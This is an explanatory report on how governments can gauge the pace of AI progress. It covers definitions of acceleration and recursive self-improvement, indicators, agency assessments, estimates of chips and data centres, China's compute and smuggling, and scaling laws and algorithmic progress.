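# How governments can assess AI progress from computing power, talent, released models and inside knowledge

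## What does a government need to know about the pace of AI progress?

The pace of AI progress is the speed at which the most capable AI systems gain new abilities. Governments have begun to assess it much as they assess rival weapons programmes, because those abilities now include finding flaws in software, writing code and carrying out parts of scientific research. A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable models and hold most of the direct evidence about how fast they improve. To estimate the pace, officials have to combine what these companies disclose with what outsiders can observe, such as chips, buildings, hiring and the models on sale.

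### What goes into a frontier model

A developer makes a model by running a training program on a very large number of specialised chips. The program passes data through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and changes those numbers little by little until the network gets better at predicting text and then at tasks such as coding. The computing power this takes, or "compute", is measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The data is text, images, code and practice problems. The algorithms are the design of the network and the recipe for training it. When researchers improve the algorithms, the same capability takes less compute, which analysts call algorithmic progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency, so a developer with ten times the training compute and algorithms three times as efficient has thirty times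 the effective compute.

Progress also requires work to find the methods. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, divides this work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). Both use compute, since most ideas must be tested before anyone knows whether they are good.

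### Four questions under one word

People use "progress" to mean four different things. The first is the level of capability, or what the best model can do today. The second is the rate, or how much that level rises in a year. The third is whether the rate is increasing, which is what "acceleration" should mean. The fourth is why the rate is increasing, if it is. AI may be speeding up its own development, or developers may simply have bought more chips. An impressive new model is good evidence about the level but, on its own, rather poor evidence about the other three.

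Rate and acceleration are the easiest to confuse, because steady exponential growth looks like acceleration in the raw numbers. Two imaginary developers can illustrate this, each measured by its time horizon. A developer's time horizon is the length of task that its best model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
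|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, time horizon | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
| Developer A, doublings that year | | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Developer B, time horizon | 1 hour | 4 hours | 32 hours | 512 hours |
| Developer B, doublings that year | | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Developer A's rate is two doublings a year throughout, so its acceleration factor, the current rate divided by the rate in a stated earlier period, is exactly 1. A chart of its hours would still bend sharply upward, because it gains 3 hours in the first year and 48 in the third. Developer B's factor in the third year is 2 relative to the first year but only 1.33 relative to the second, so a factor means very little without a stated baseline.

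Anthropic reports that the time horizon of AI models has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier, an acceleration factor of 1.75. It illustrates the increase with three of its own models, whose time horizons were about four minutes (Claude Opus 3, March 2024), an hour and a half (Claude Sonnet 3.7, a year later) and 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, a year after that). On their own, these three points show a slowdown, from a roughly 22-fold gain in the first year to an eightfold gain in the second. Three models from one company are too few to overturn a longer trend, but they show that the choice of models can determine whether an analyst finds acceleration.

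Governments need separate evidence of what is causing progress to speed up. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rulebook, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. First, the company must observe or expect capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speed-up must be plausibly attributable to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. A developer that doubled its pace by buying chips would meet only the first condition. In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold; Cotra argues that it already has.

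### Recursive self-improvement

The idea that AI might accelerate its own progress goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". This follows only if each machine's added ability outweighs the added difficulty of the next improvement. If good ideas get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, the machines still improve, but more and more slowly.

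Writers use the terms "automated AI research and development" and "recursive self-improvement" in quite different ways. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has the broadest usage, counting any use of AI that accelerates progress in the field as automated AI research and development. That covers both a coding assistant that saves an engineer an hour and "full automation", in which AI systems drive the entire process. The paper deliberately draws no clean line between helping researchers and replacing them. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement far more narrowly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026 uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing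 delegation of research work to AI, and "recursive self-improvement" for the version that needs no human intervention. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* emphasises compounding, in which a system improves itself and then uses the improved version to make further improvements.

Sources disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet" in mid-2026, while the blogger Linch's *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (2026) places the world in the "early-to-middle stages". Some of the disagreement comes from the few months between the two pieces, but much of it comes from different definitions. A minister would do better to ask separately whether AI research is being automated and whether each gain speeds the next. AI research automation, the use of AI to do the work of improving AI, has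 plainly started. The feedback loop is harder to establish, and a company could automate a great deal of its research without creating such a loop. Toner and colleagues describe scenarios that range from an explosion to an early plateau.

### Indicators

Analysts can't measure any of this directly, so they rely on indicators. Input indicators cover the chips, electricity, data, money and researchers that developers use. Process indicators cover how a company works internally, such as how much of its code AI writes, how large a task staff will hand to an AI agent, or how long the company uses a model itself before releasing it. Output indicators cover the results, including scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), time horizons, and capability indices, which combine a model's results on many benchmarks into one number.

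Analysts also sort indicators by whether they move before the change they are meant to signal (leading) or after it (lagging). Toner and colleagues treat benchmarks of research skill as potentially leading, because a model must be able to do a task before anyone adopts it for that task, and company data on actual use as lagging. Hiring could lag badly, because if AI took over research work quickly, it might sideline staff before recruitment changed.

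Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on what the analyst is trying to foresee. The test scores of a newly released model may give early warning of what criminals or businesses will do with it next year. The same scores lag behind what its developer can do, because the developer's researchers often use new models before the public gets them. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post on a British government letter, says this internal use lasts months.

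### Who makes the assessments, and of whom

Governments need different methods in three settings, and the easiest is a domestic company that cooperates. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Department of Commerce, does this work. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives CAISI a mandate to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy think tank close to the Trump administration, counted 20 to 30 full-time staff at CAISI in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. It put CAISI's total funding since 2024 at $30 million, against more than $330 million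 for AISI. The think tank was arguing for a bigger CAISI budget, but even a generous correction for that would leave a wide gap. Officials in this setting can ask questions and test models, but they still depend on what the company chose to measure and is willing to share.

A government can test a foreign rival's released models, even though the rival does not answer its questions. CAISI's mandate covers the capabilities of "adversary" systems and the state of international competition. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai developed and lets anyone download. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks and found that they performed like the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

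A narrowing gap of that kind does not show how good the rival's own research is, because the rival may be catching up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, joined the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in an advisory accusing China-based companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. A government needs intelligence collection to learn what happens inside such companies, and Toner and colleagues suggest it as an option for the United States and its allies. According to the America First Policy Institute, the White House's AI Action Plan already gives CAISI a role in collecting intelligence on foreign frontier projects.

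In the third setting, a concealed project, the analyst first has to establish whether the project exists. There may be no released model to test and no acknowledged data centre. Anthropic considers training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos", partly because they use general-purpose inputs, such as chips that also serve ordinary customers. A domestic company that shares its released models but does not disclose a much better internal one also belongs partly in this setting.

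Legislatures mostly receive assessments rather than make them, though they can summon people and ask for reports. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to require a quarterly CAISI report on AI development and competition, with a classified annex. Its recipients would include the leaders of the House and Senate intelligence committees.

### What agencies have said in public

Two official statements from 2026 show why the four questions matter. On 22 June the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). They predicted that frontier models would exceed industry expectations and transform both attack and defence in cyberspace, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." This is a forecast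 about the level of capability in one field, addressed to company boards that need to patch their systems. The agencies gave no rate of improvement, no baseline and no evidence that the rate was rising, so it would be a mistake to cite the statement as an intelligence finding that AI progress is accelerating.

The second statement does concern acceleration and its cause. On 29 November, AISI's directors briefed the prime minister on AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they judged that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could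 advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. ai-monitor traces the letter's main figures on pace to OpenAI, Anthropic, and an estimate that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based on internal company data. So even a well-funded state institute relied on the developers for its evidence.

The message lost some of its uncertainty as it spread. Burnham read the caveat aloud to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. But the government's own account, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), quotes Burnham as saying "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point" and omits the caveat. AISI's primer, published the same day, acknowledged that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

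### Strategic surprise

Governments have reason to pay attention even if they are not confident that an explosion is coming. Toner and colleagues drew their findings from a closed workshop in July 2025 with people from frontier companies, government, academia and civil society. The participants disagreed widely about how likely extreme scenarios were, but broadly agreed that such scenarios are possible and justify preparation now. Toner and colleagues concluded that automated AI research is a potential source of "major strategic surprise". In the scenario they describe, research speeds up enormously in secret inside a company and outsiders see few effects until the resulting systems start operating in the world and suddenly have a very large impact. This is expert judgement about what could happen, with no measurement behind it, and Toner and colleagues doubt that new data would let anyone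 detect or rule out an explosion in advance.

AI progress has already surprised the US government, though less severely than an intelligence explosion would. According to analysts at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, the White House hastily assembled a task force in the days after Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model in 2026, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in bank chiefs. Weeks later, CISA, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model.

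The America First Policy Institute argues that a small office extrapolating known trends could have foreseen AI's energy shortage years ahead. That is a fair point about steady trends, but extrapolation becomes unreliable when progress accelerates. If a law takes two years to pass and time horizons double every seven months, models will handle tasks about 11 times as long by the time it takes effect. If time horizons double every four months, the tasks will be 64 times as long. In the scenario that worries Toner and colleagues, the trend in released models could stay steady while progress in internal models accelerated.

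Which warnings and remedies are useful depends on the cause of any acceleration. If the cause is more chips, governments can anticipate the next rise by counting chips and restrain it by limiting their supply. If the cause is AI systems doing AI research, the pace could keep rising for some time even if the number of chips stays flat. Chips would still matter in that case, since Toner and colleagues expect a company's compute to determine how many copies of an automated researcher it can run, and how fast.

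## How can outsiders count a developer's chips and data centres?

Outsiders can estimate how many AI chips suppliers sell worldwide and how many a particular building holds. It is harder to work out which developer uses them, and for what. Much of the public work comes from Epoch AI, a research group that publishes its data and methods, so figures that look independent often share its assumptions.

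Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100, from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Its peak speed is just under 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a format developers commonly use to train and run models. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These speeds come from data sheets, and chips run well below them in practice.

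### Chip sales

Analysts can estimate how many AI chips a designer has sold by splitting its AI chip revenue among the models on sale and dividing each part by that model's average price. They can check the result against shipment figures where companies publish them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 791,000 H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024, at around $25,000 each, for a total of $19.8 billion. It puts a 90% chance on the true number being between 676,000 and 930,000. If the average price was actually $22,000, the same revenue would mean about 900,000 chips.

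Most of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are wider than that, extending a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Nvidia's figures are the most reliable because the company reports its revenue from AI computing and has disclosed some shipments. Epoch AI is least confident in its estimates for the chips Amazon designs for its own data centres. Google also designs its own chips, but it buys them through a supplier, Broadcom, whose accounts give analysts some evidence. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Broadcom's shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 chips, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power doubled because Google had also moved to faster chips.

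The database leaves out smaller chip designers, which makes its world total too low. But it also overstates the compute in use, because it counts chips on delivery, sometimes well before anyone plugs them in, and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired.

### Satellite images and building permits

A search for data centres usually begins with news reports, company announcements or newly cleared land. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free, low-resolution satellite images show when builders clear the land and put on the roof. Analysts buy images sharp enough to count the fans on the cooling equipment.

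Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so analysts can use a data centre's cooling capacity to estimate its "IT power", the electrical capacity of the computing hardware alone. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to predict a unit's capacity from its type, size and fans. To estimate IT power, it multiplies that capacity by the number of units and divides by a factor for heat from other equipment. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers converts to almost exactly the same figure.

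In principle, a unit's real capacity could be half or double the prediction. In the cases Epoch AI could check against another figure, its predictions fell between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data. More broadly, Epoch AI claims that its estimates of a site's IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.

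The large errors come from misreading the cooling equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings are easy to underestimate because they can house tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside.

Permits can provide details that photographs can't show. American developers normally need an air-quality permit for diesel backup generators, and the application may list every generator, the planned buildings and the owner. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak power demand, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly much lower, so using it to estimate demand would underestimate those sites. Permits also describe plans, so estimates of future capacity based on them are too high when builders delay or shrink a project.

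Satellite counts underestimate the world's total AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the sites it has found hold 46% of global AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

### Electricity supply

An analyst can also start from a site's power supply. Substations and gas turbines are visible from above, and grid operators and utilities sometimes announce large new customers. Dividing the site's total power by an overhead factor for cooling and lighting gives the power used by its IT equipment. Epoch AI assumes a factor of 1.2 for large companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other operators, so misjudging the type of operator changes the result by about 17%.

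Epoch AI gathered six estimates of the total power per building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, based on power reports, cooling and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

Estimates of compute based on electricity supply tend to be too high, because owners install enough for peak demand and for chips that have yet to arrive. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity. Analysts who look only at grid records can also underestimate compute, because they miss a site's own generators. For example, Colossus 2, the data centre of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in Memphis, Tennessee, gets power from gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi.

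### Company disclosures

Owners sometimes publish their chip counts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) relies heavily on the S-1 filing that SpaceX made before selling shares to the public, which gives both chip counts and megawatts for the site. A chip count is better evidence than a count of cooling fans, but it can still be misread. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs, so confusing superchips with GPUs can double or halve the estimate for a site.

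Company accounts provide a rougher measure. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending growth is a poor measure of compute growth, because chips perform more operations per dollar and per watt each year. For instance, OpenAI tripled its data centre power in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that better chips raised the growth in its computing power to about fourfold a year.

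Companies choose what to announce, and they like to announce expansion, so their figures for future capacity tend to be too high, although they have legal reasons to be careful in securities filings. They much less often disclose who rents which building.

### From megawatts to compute

Colossus 2 can illustrate how an analyst gets from a power estimate to a quantity of compute. Epoch AI's figure for September 2026 was 946 megawatts of IT power. The calculation has two steps:

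chips = IT power / power per chip

compute = chips × speed × utilisation × time

SpaceX's filing describes three batches of Nvidia chips: 110,000 drawing about 210 megawatts, another 110,000 drawing 220, and at least 220,000 more drawing over 400. Together, these 440,000 chips draw about 830 megawatts, or 1.89 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server. Epoch AI adds 14% for networking and other hardware, which brings the total to 2.15 kilowatts per chip. Dividing 946 megawatts by 2.15 kilowatts gives 440,000 chips.

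This is circular, because Epoch AI obtained the 946 megawatts from the same chip counts. The equipment outside is a better test. The visible cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the turbines about 900, enough for 395,000 and 419,000 chips respectively. SpaceX's numbers are therefore plausible, though slightly high.

Epoch AI puts the whole site's peak speed at 2.2 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second, or about 5 × 10¹⁵ per chip. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips average, after idle time and time spent waiting for data. The table uses an assumed utilisation of 30%, with a range of 20% to 40%, over 90 days. For power, it applies the factor of 1.4 in each direction, as if the analyst had no filing to use.

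| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power (megawatts) | 676 | 946 | 1,324 |
| Chips | 314,000 | 440,000 | 616,000 |
| Utilisation (assumed) | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Operations in 90 days, whole site | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 5.1 × 10²⁷ | 9.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Operations in 90 days, a quarter of the site | 0.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁷ |

The estimates for the whole site span a fourfold range. The highest and lowest require both inputs to be wrong in the same direction, so the truth probably lies nearer the middle. The last row matters more, because an analyst who doesn't know whether a training run used the whole site or a quarter of it faces a sixteenfold range, and better satellite images would do little to narrow it.

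Such estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Colossus 2 second in early November, behind a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts and 1.48 million H100-equivalents, which put it first again. Epoch AI had earlier forecast 1.4 million H100-equivalents for 2026, so forecasts a year or so ahead can be quite accurate when construction is well under way.

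### How fast the total is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Growth looks much faster in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, which measures the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The nine-month doubling concerns new chips sold each quarter, while Li counts all the chips sold to date. That difference matters little, since the 8-bit compute of all those chips grew 2.6 times over the same year, close to the rate of about 2.5 times a year that a nine-month doubling implies.

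Nearly all of the gap arises because *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) combines arithmetic speed with memory and communication between chips. A model writes its output piece by piece, and for each piece the chips have to fetch a large part of the model's billions of numbers from memory and pass results to one another, so a chip with very fast arithmetic can spend much of its time waiting. Newer chips improved more on the combined measure than in arithmetic alone, so the capacity to run agents grew about 1.8 times as much as 8-bit compute. For a government that worries about AI doing AI research, the faster-growing figure may well be more relevant, because it bears on how many automated researchers a company could run.

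### China

Analysts find Chinese compute much harder to estimate. The chips come from domestic factories, legal or smuggled imports, and rented machines abroad, and analysts need different evidence for each.

Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer that Epoch AI tracks, publishes no revenue figures that analysts could divide by a chip price to estimate sales volume. Epoch AI's central estimate for Huawei in the third quarter of 2024 is about 45,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 5% of its figure for Nvidia. Adding up the ends of its intervals for the two Huawei chips gives a range of 32,000 to 65,000. Epoch AI calls these intervals "relatively unprincipled". It also repeats the same numbers for the first three quarters of the year, so they look more like a yearly guess split into equal parts than a count.

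Outsiders can also estimate chip production from the supply of the scarcest component, high-bandwidth memory. AI chips need stacks of this fast memory beside the processor, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much compute from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two puts Huawei's total compute output at about 0.5% of Nvidia's. By 2028, Nvidia's lead is projected to shrink to 11 times in memory but grow to nine times in compute per gigabyte, which would put Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's.

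The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that was making a case for keeping American export controls, is similarly pessimistic about Huawei. It argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave the company below half of Nvidia's output. Taken literally, that means a starting point under half a percent. The drop from 5% in 2024 to half a percent in 2026 is partly real, since Nvidia's output grew so fast, but some of it may come from the change of method.

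Satellite images help to check these numbers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Analysts judged that buildings there were running because the images showed water vapour above the cooling towers, colour smears from moving fan blades, and cars parked outside. By August 2026 the campus had an estimated 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, against nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2, so an analyst who assumed the campus used Nvidia's newest chips would have overestimated its computing power by a factor of about two and a half.

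The images don't show which type of chip a data centre uses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on 6 November 2026 the group cut its estimate for another Huawei campus, at Wuhu, from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000. Its power estimate barely changed, from 199 megawatts to 197, but it had revised its assumptions about which chips were inside and now included about 84,000 H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China.

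Smuggling adds to the total. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He had never before acknowledged smuggling to China, according to *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (NPR, 2026). Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, as *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) notes. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and said that no company alone can stop smuggling. The seller's testimony is strong evidence that smuggling happens but much weaker evidence of the amount, because by Huang's own account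 Nvidia did not believe that the customers it sold to were diverting chips.

Trade statistics allow a rough estimate of the chips smuggled along one route. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At $25,000 per H100, this would be about 120,000 chips, more compute than the Horinger campus had in August. The true number for this route could easily be lower, since smugglers charge a premium and often ship complete servers. Chips smuggled by other routes would add to the total.

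Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad never enter China. Mollman lists this remote access among lawmakers' concerns, alongside purchases through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. A count by location assigns rented chips to the country that houses them, so the 10% understates what Chinese developers can use. Such a count also understates China's share when the records of smuggled chips end at a port in Malaysia.

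Export policy could change China's total compute faster than Huawei can. CFR calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would add more compute than China could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this implies that Chinese factories will need at least two years to make three million H100-equivalents, whereas Broadcom shipped two million in a single quarter.

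ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* separately estimates China's total computing power. It uses Epoch AI's conversion into H100-equivalents, so its estimate is not fully independent of Epoch's. ChinaTalk argues that Washington needs something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, which requires sellers to identify their buyers, and hopes that the US government already has a credible secret estimate.

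### Training, experiments or customers

A developer can use the same chips to train a new model, run research experiments or serve paying customers. All three uses draw power and produce heat, and none of the four methods can show how a site's chips are divided among them. Drone-mounted thermal cameras can help establish that a building is operating, but they can't identify the program its chips are running.

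Outsiders are often unsure who uses the chips in a data centre, and sometimes who owns them. SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use them too, and the contracts for such arrangements are often secret. In October 2026 Epoch AI changed the listed chip owner of one Chinese site from VNET, a data centre company, to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and marked the new entry "speculative". Analysts also cannot simply attribute unclaimed chips to the frontier companies, because most of the world's AI compute probably lies elsewhere.

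How a company divides its chips between uses matters for the question of acceleration. If it moved a third of them from serving customers to automated research, it could greatly increase its research effort without buying chips or building data centres. Outsiders might notice slower service or stricter limits on customers, but these have many other possible causes. Reliable figures on the split have to come from inside the company, either voluntarily or because the law requires them.

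### How much a hidden project could do

Epoch AI generally includes a site if it will reach about 100 megawatts, and it often misses smaller ones. A hidden 100-megawatt site with the same chips as Colossus 2 would hold about 46,000 of them. That is equivalent to 117,000 H100s, compared with 100,000 in the world's leading data centre in mid-2024. The hidden site could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 30% utilisation, a tenth of the central estimate for Colossus 2. It would cost about $3.8 billion, based on Epoch AI's standard figure of $38 billion per gigawatt.

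Sales records would not expose a hidden 100-megawatt site either. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. If they hold 46% of the world's AI compute, about 18 gigawatts is at sites it has not identified, and 100 megawatts is about half a percent of that. An intelligence agency can do better by following particular shipments or intercepting communications, but an analyst with public data would need luck to find the site.

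A developer could also spread a project across several hidden sites. Ten sites of 95 megawatts each would match the September capacity of Colossus 2. Splitting one training run among them is awkward because the chips must keep exchanging results over long distances. Separate experiments and copies of an AI system doing research need far less contact, so dispersal would hamper automated research less than it would hamper training a very large model. The developer would still have to obtain 440,000 chips without the sellers, the shippers or a rival's spies noticing, and every extra site adds builders and utility staff who might talk.

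A single site on the scale of Colossus 2, with about $36 billion of buildings and equipment and its own gas turbines, would be very difficult to conceal. A developer with a large acknowledged data centre could more easily hide a secret project there, because the project would use capacity whose cooling fans analysts had already counted.

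## How well do computing power and data predict capability?

An estimate of a developer's chips is useful to a government only if it helps predict what the developer's models will be able to do. Over several years, compute predicts this fairly well, because models improve quite regularly as their training runs get larger. The prediction becomes much less certain when an analyst has to guess how good the developer's methods and data are.

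### Scaling laws

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results. Analysts call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that the team built to test it:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because text can't be predicted perfectly. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger network and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that increasing both at about the same rate works best.

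The formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Ten times the compute would lower the predicted loss to 1.86. A developer can plan a training run around such a forecast, but analysts can't tell from a loss of 1.86 whether the model can find flaws in software. They have to estimate that from how benchmark scores rose with compute in the past.

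The formula also covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now put a lot of effort into later stages, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) still treat Chinchilla as the basic model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but note that developers have mostly not published scaling laws for reinforcement learning.

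### Effective compute

Because effective compute is the product of training compute and efficiency, the growth rates of the two add up when they are expressed in logarithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year since 2010. With a factor of 4.5, and efficiency that triples each year, the sum is

ln 4.5 + ln 3 = 1.50 + 1.10 = 2.60

which means that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, with compute contributing 58% of the growth. If efficiency instead rises tenfold a year, effective compute grows 45-fold and compute contributes only 40%. Ho, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, concluded that compute had mattered more than efficiency over the previous decade. Whether that is still true depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right.

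Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the main estimates, including those by Ho, by Whitfill and by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. The ranges are 80% or 95% intervals.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× |
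| MIRI's overall guess, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI's best guess, 2026, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges are so wide because outsiders have few models to study and often don't know how much compute went into them. One method is to pick a level of capability and track how the minimum compute needed to reach it falls over time, but this can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute, which would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, a year. The alternative is to fit a statistical model to all the data, but the usual version assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

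MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its headline figure on subjective weights for different levels of capability. The figure describes the fall in computing power needed to match a level that someone else has already reached, and matching a level is probably easier than reaching it first. Prices offer a separate check. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. This is the cost of running models rather than training them, so it supports the lower estimates only loosely.

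### What drives algorithmic progress

An efficiency gain of 10× a year is hard to reconcile with how little the design of the networks has changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At that rate, efficiency would have risen roughly a millionfold between them, yet Epoch AI considers their designs fairly similar.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that much of the gain comes from better training data. Developers used to train models on raw web pages. They now use heavily filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks developers care about. Millidge relies more on experience than on detailed evidence, but the argument is consistent with how models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute.

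Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues offer a different explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. To account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, they removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much efficiency fell. Together with estimates from other research, these experiments explained a gain of less than 100-fold. They attribute most of the rest to innovations whose benefit grows with scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The large total is quite speculative because it depends on extending such trends to 10²³ operations, about 100,000 times the scale of the experiments.

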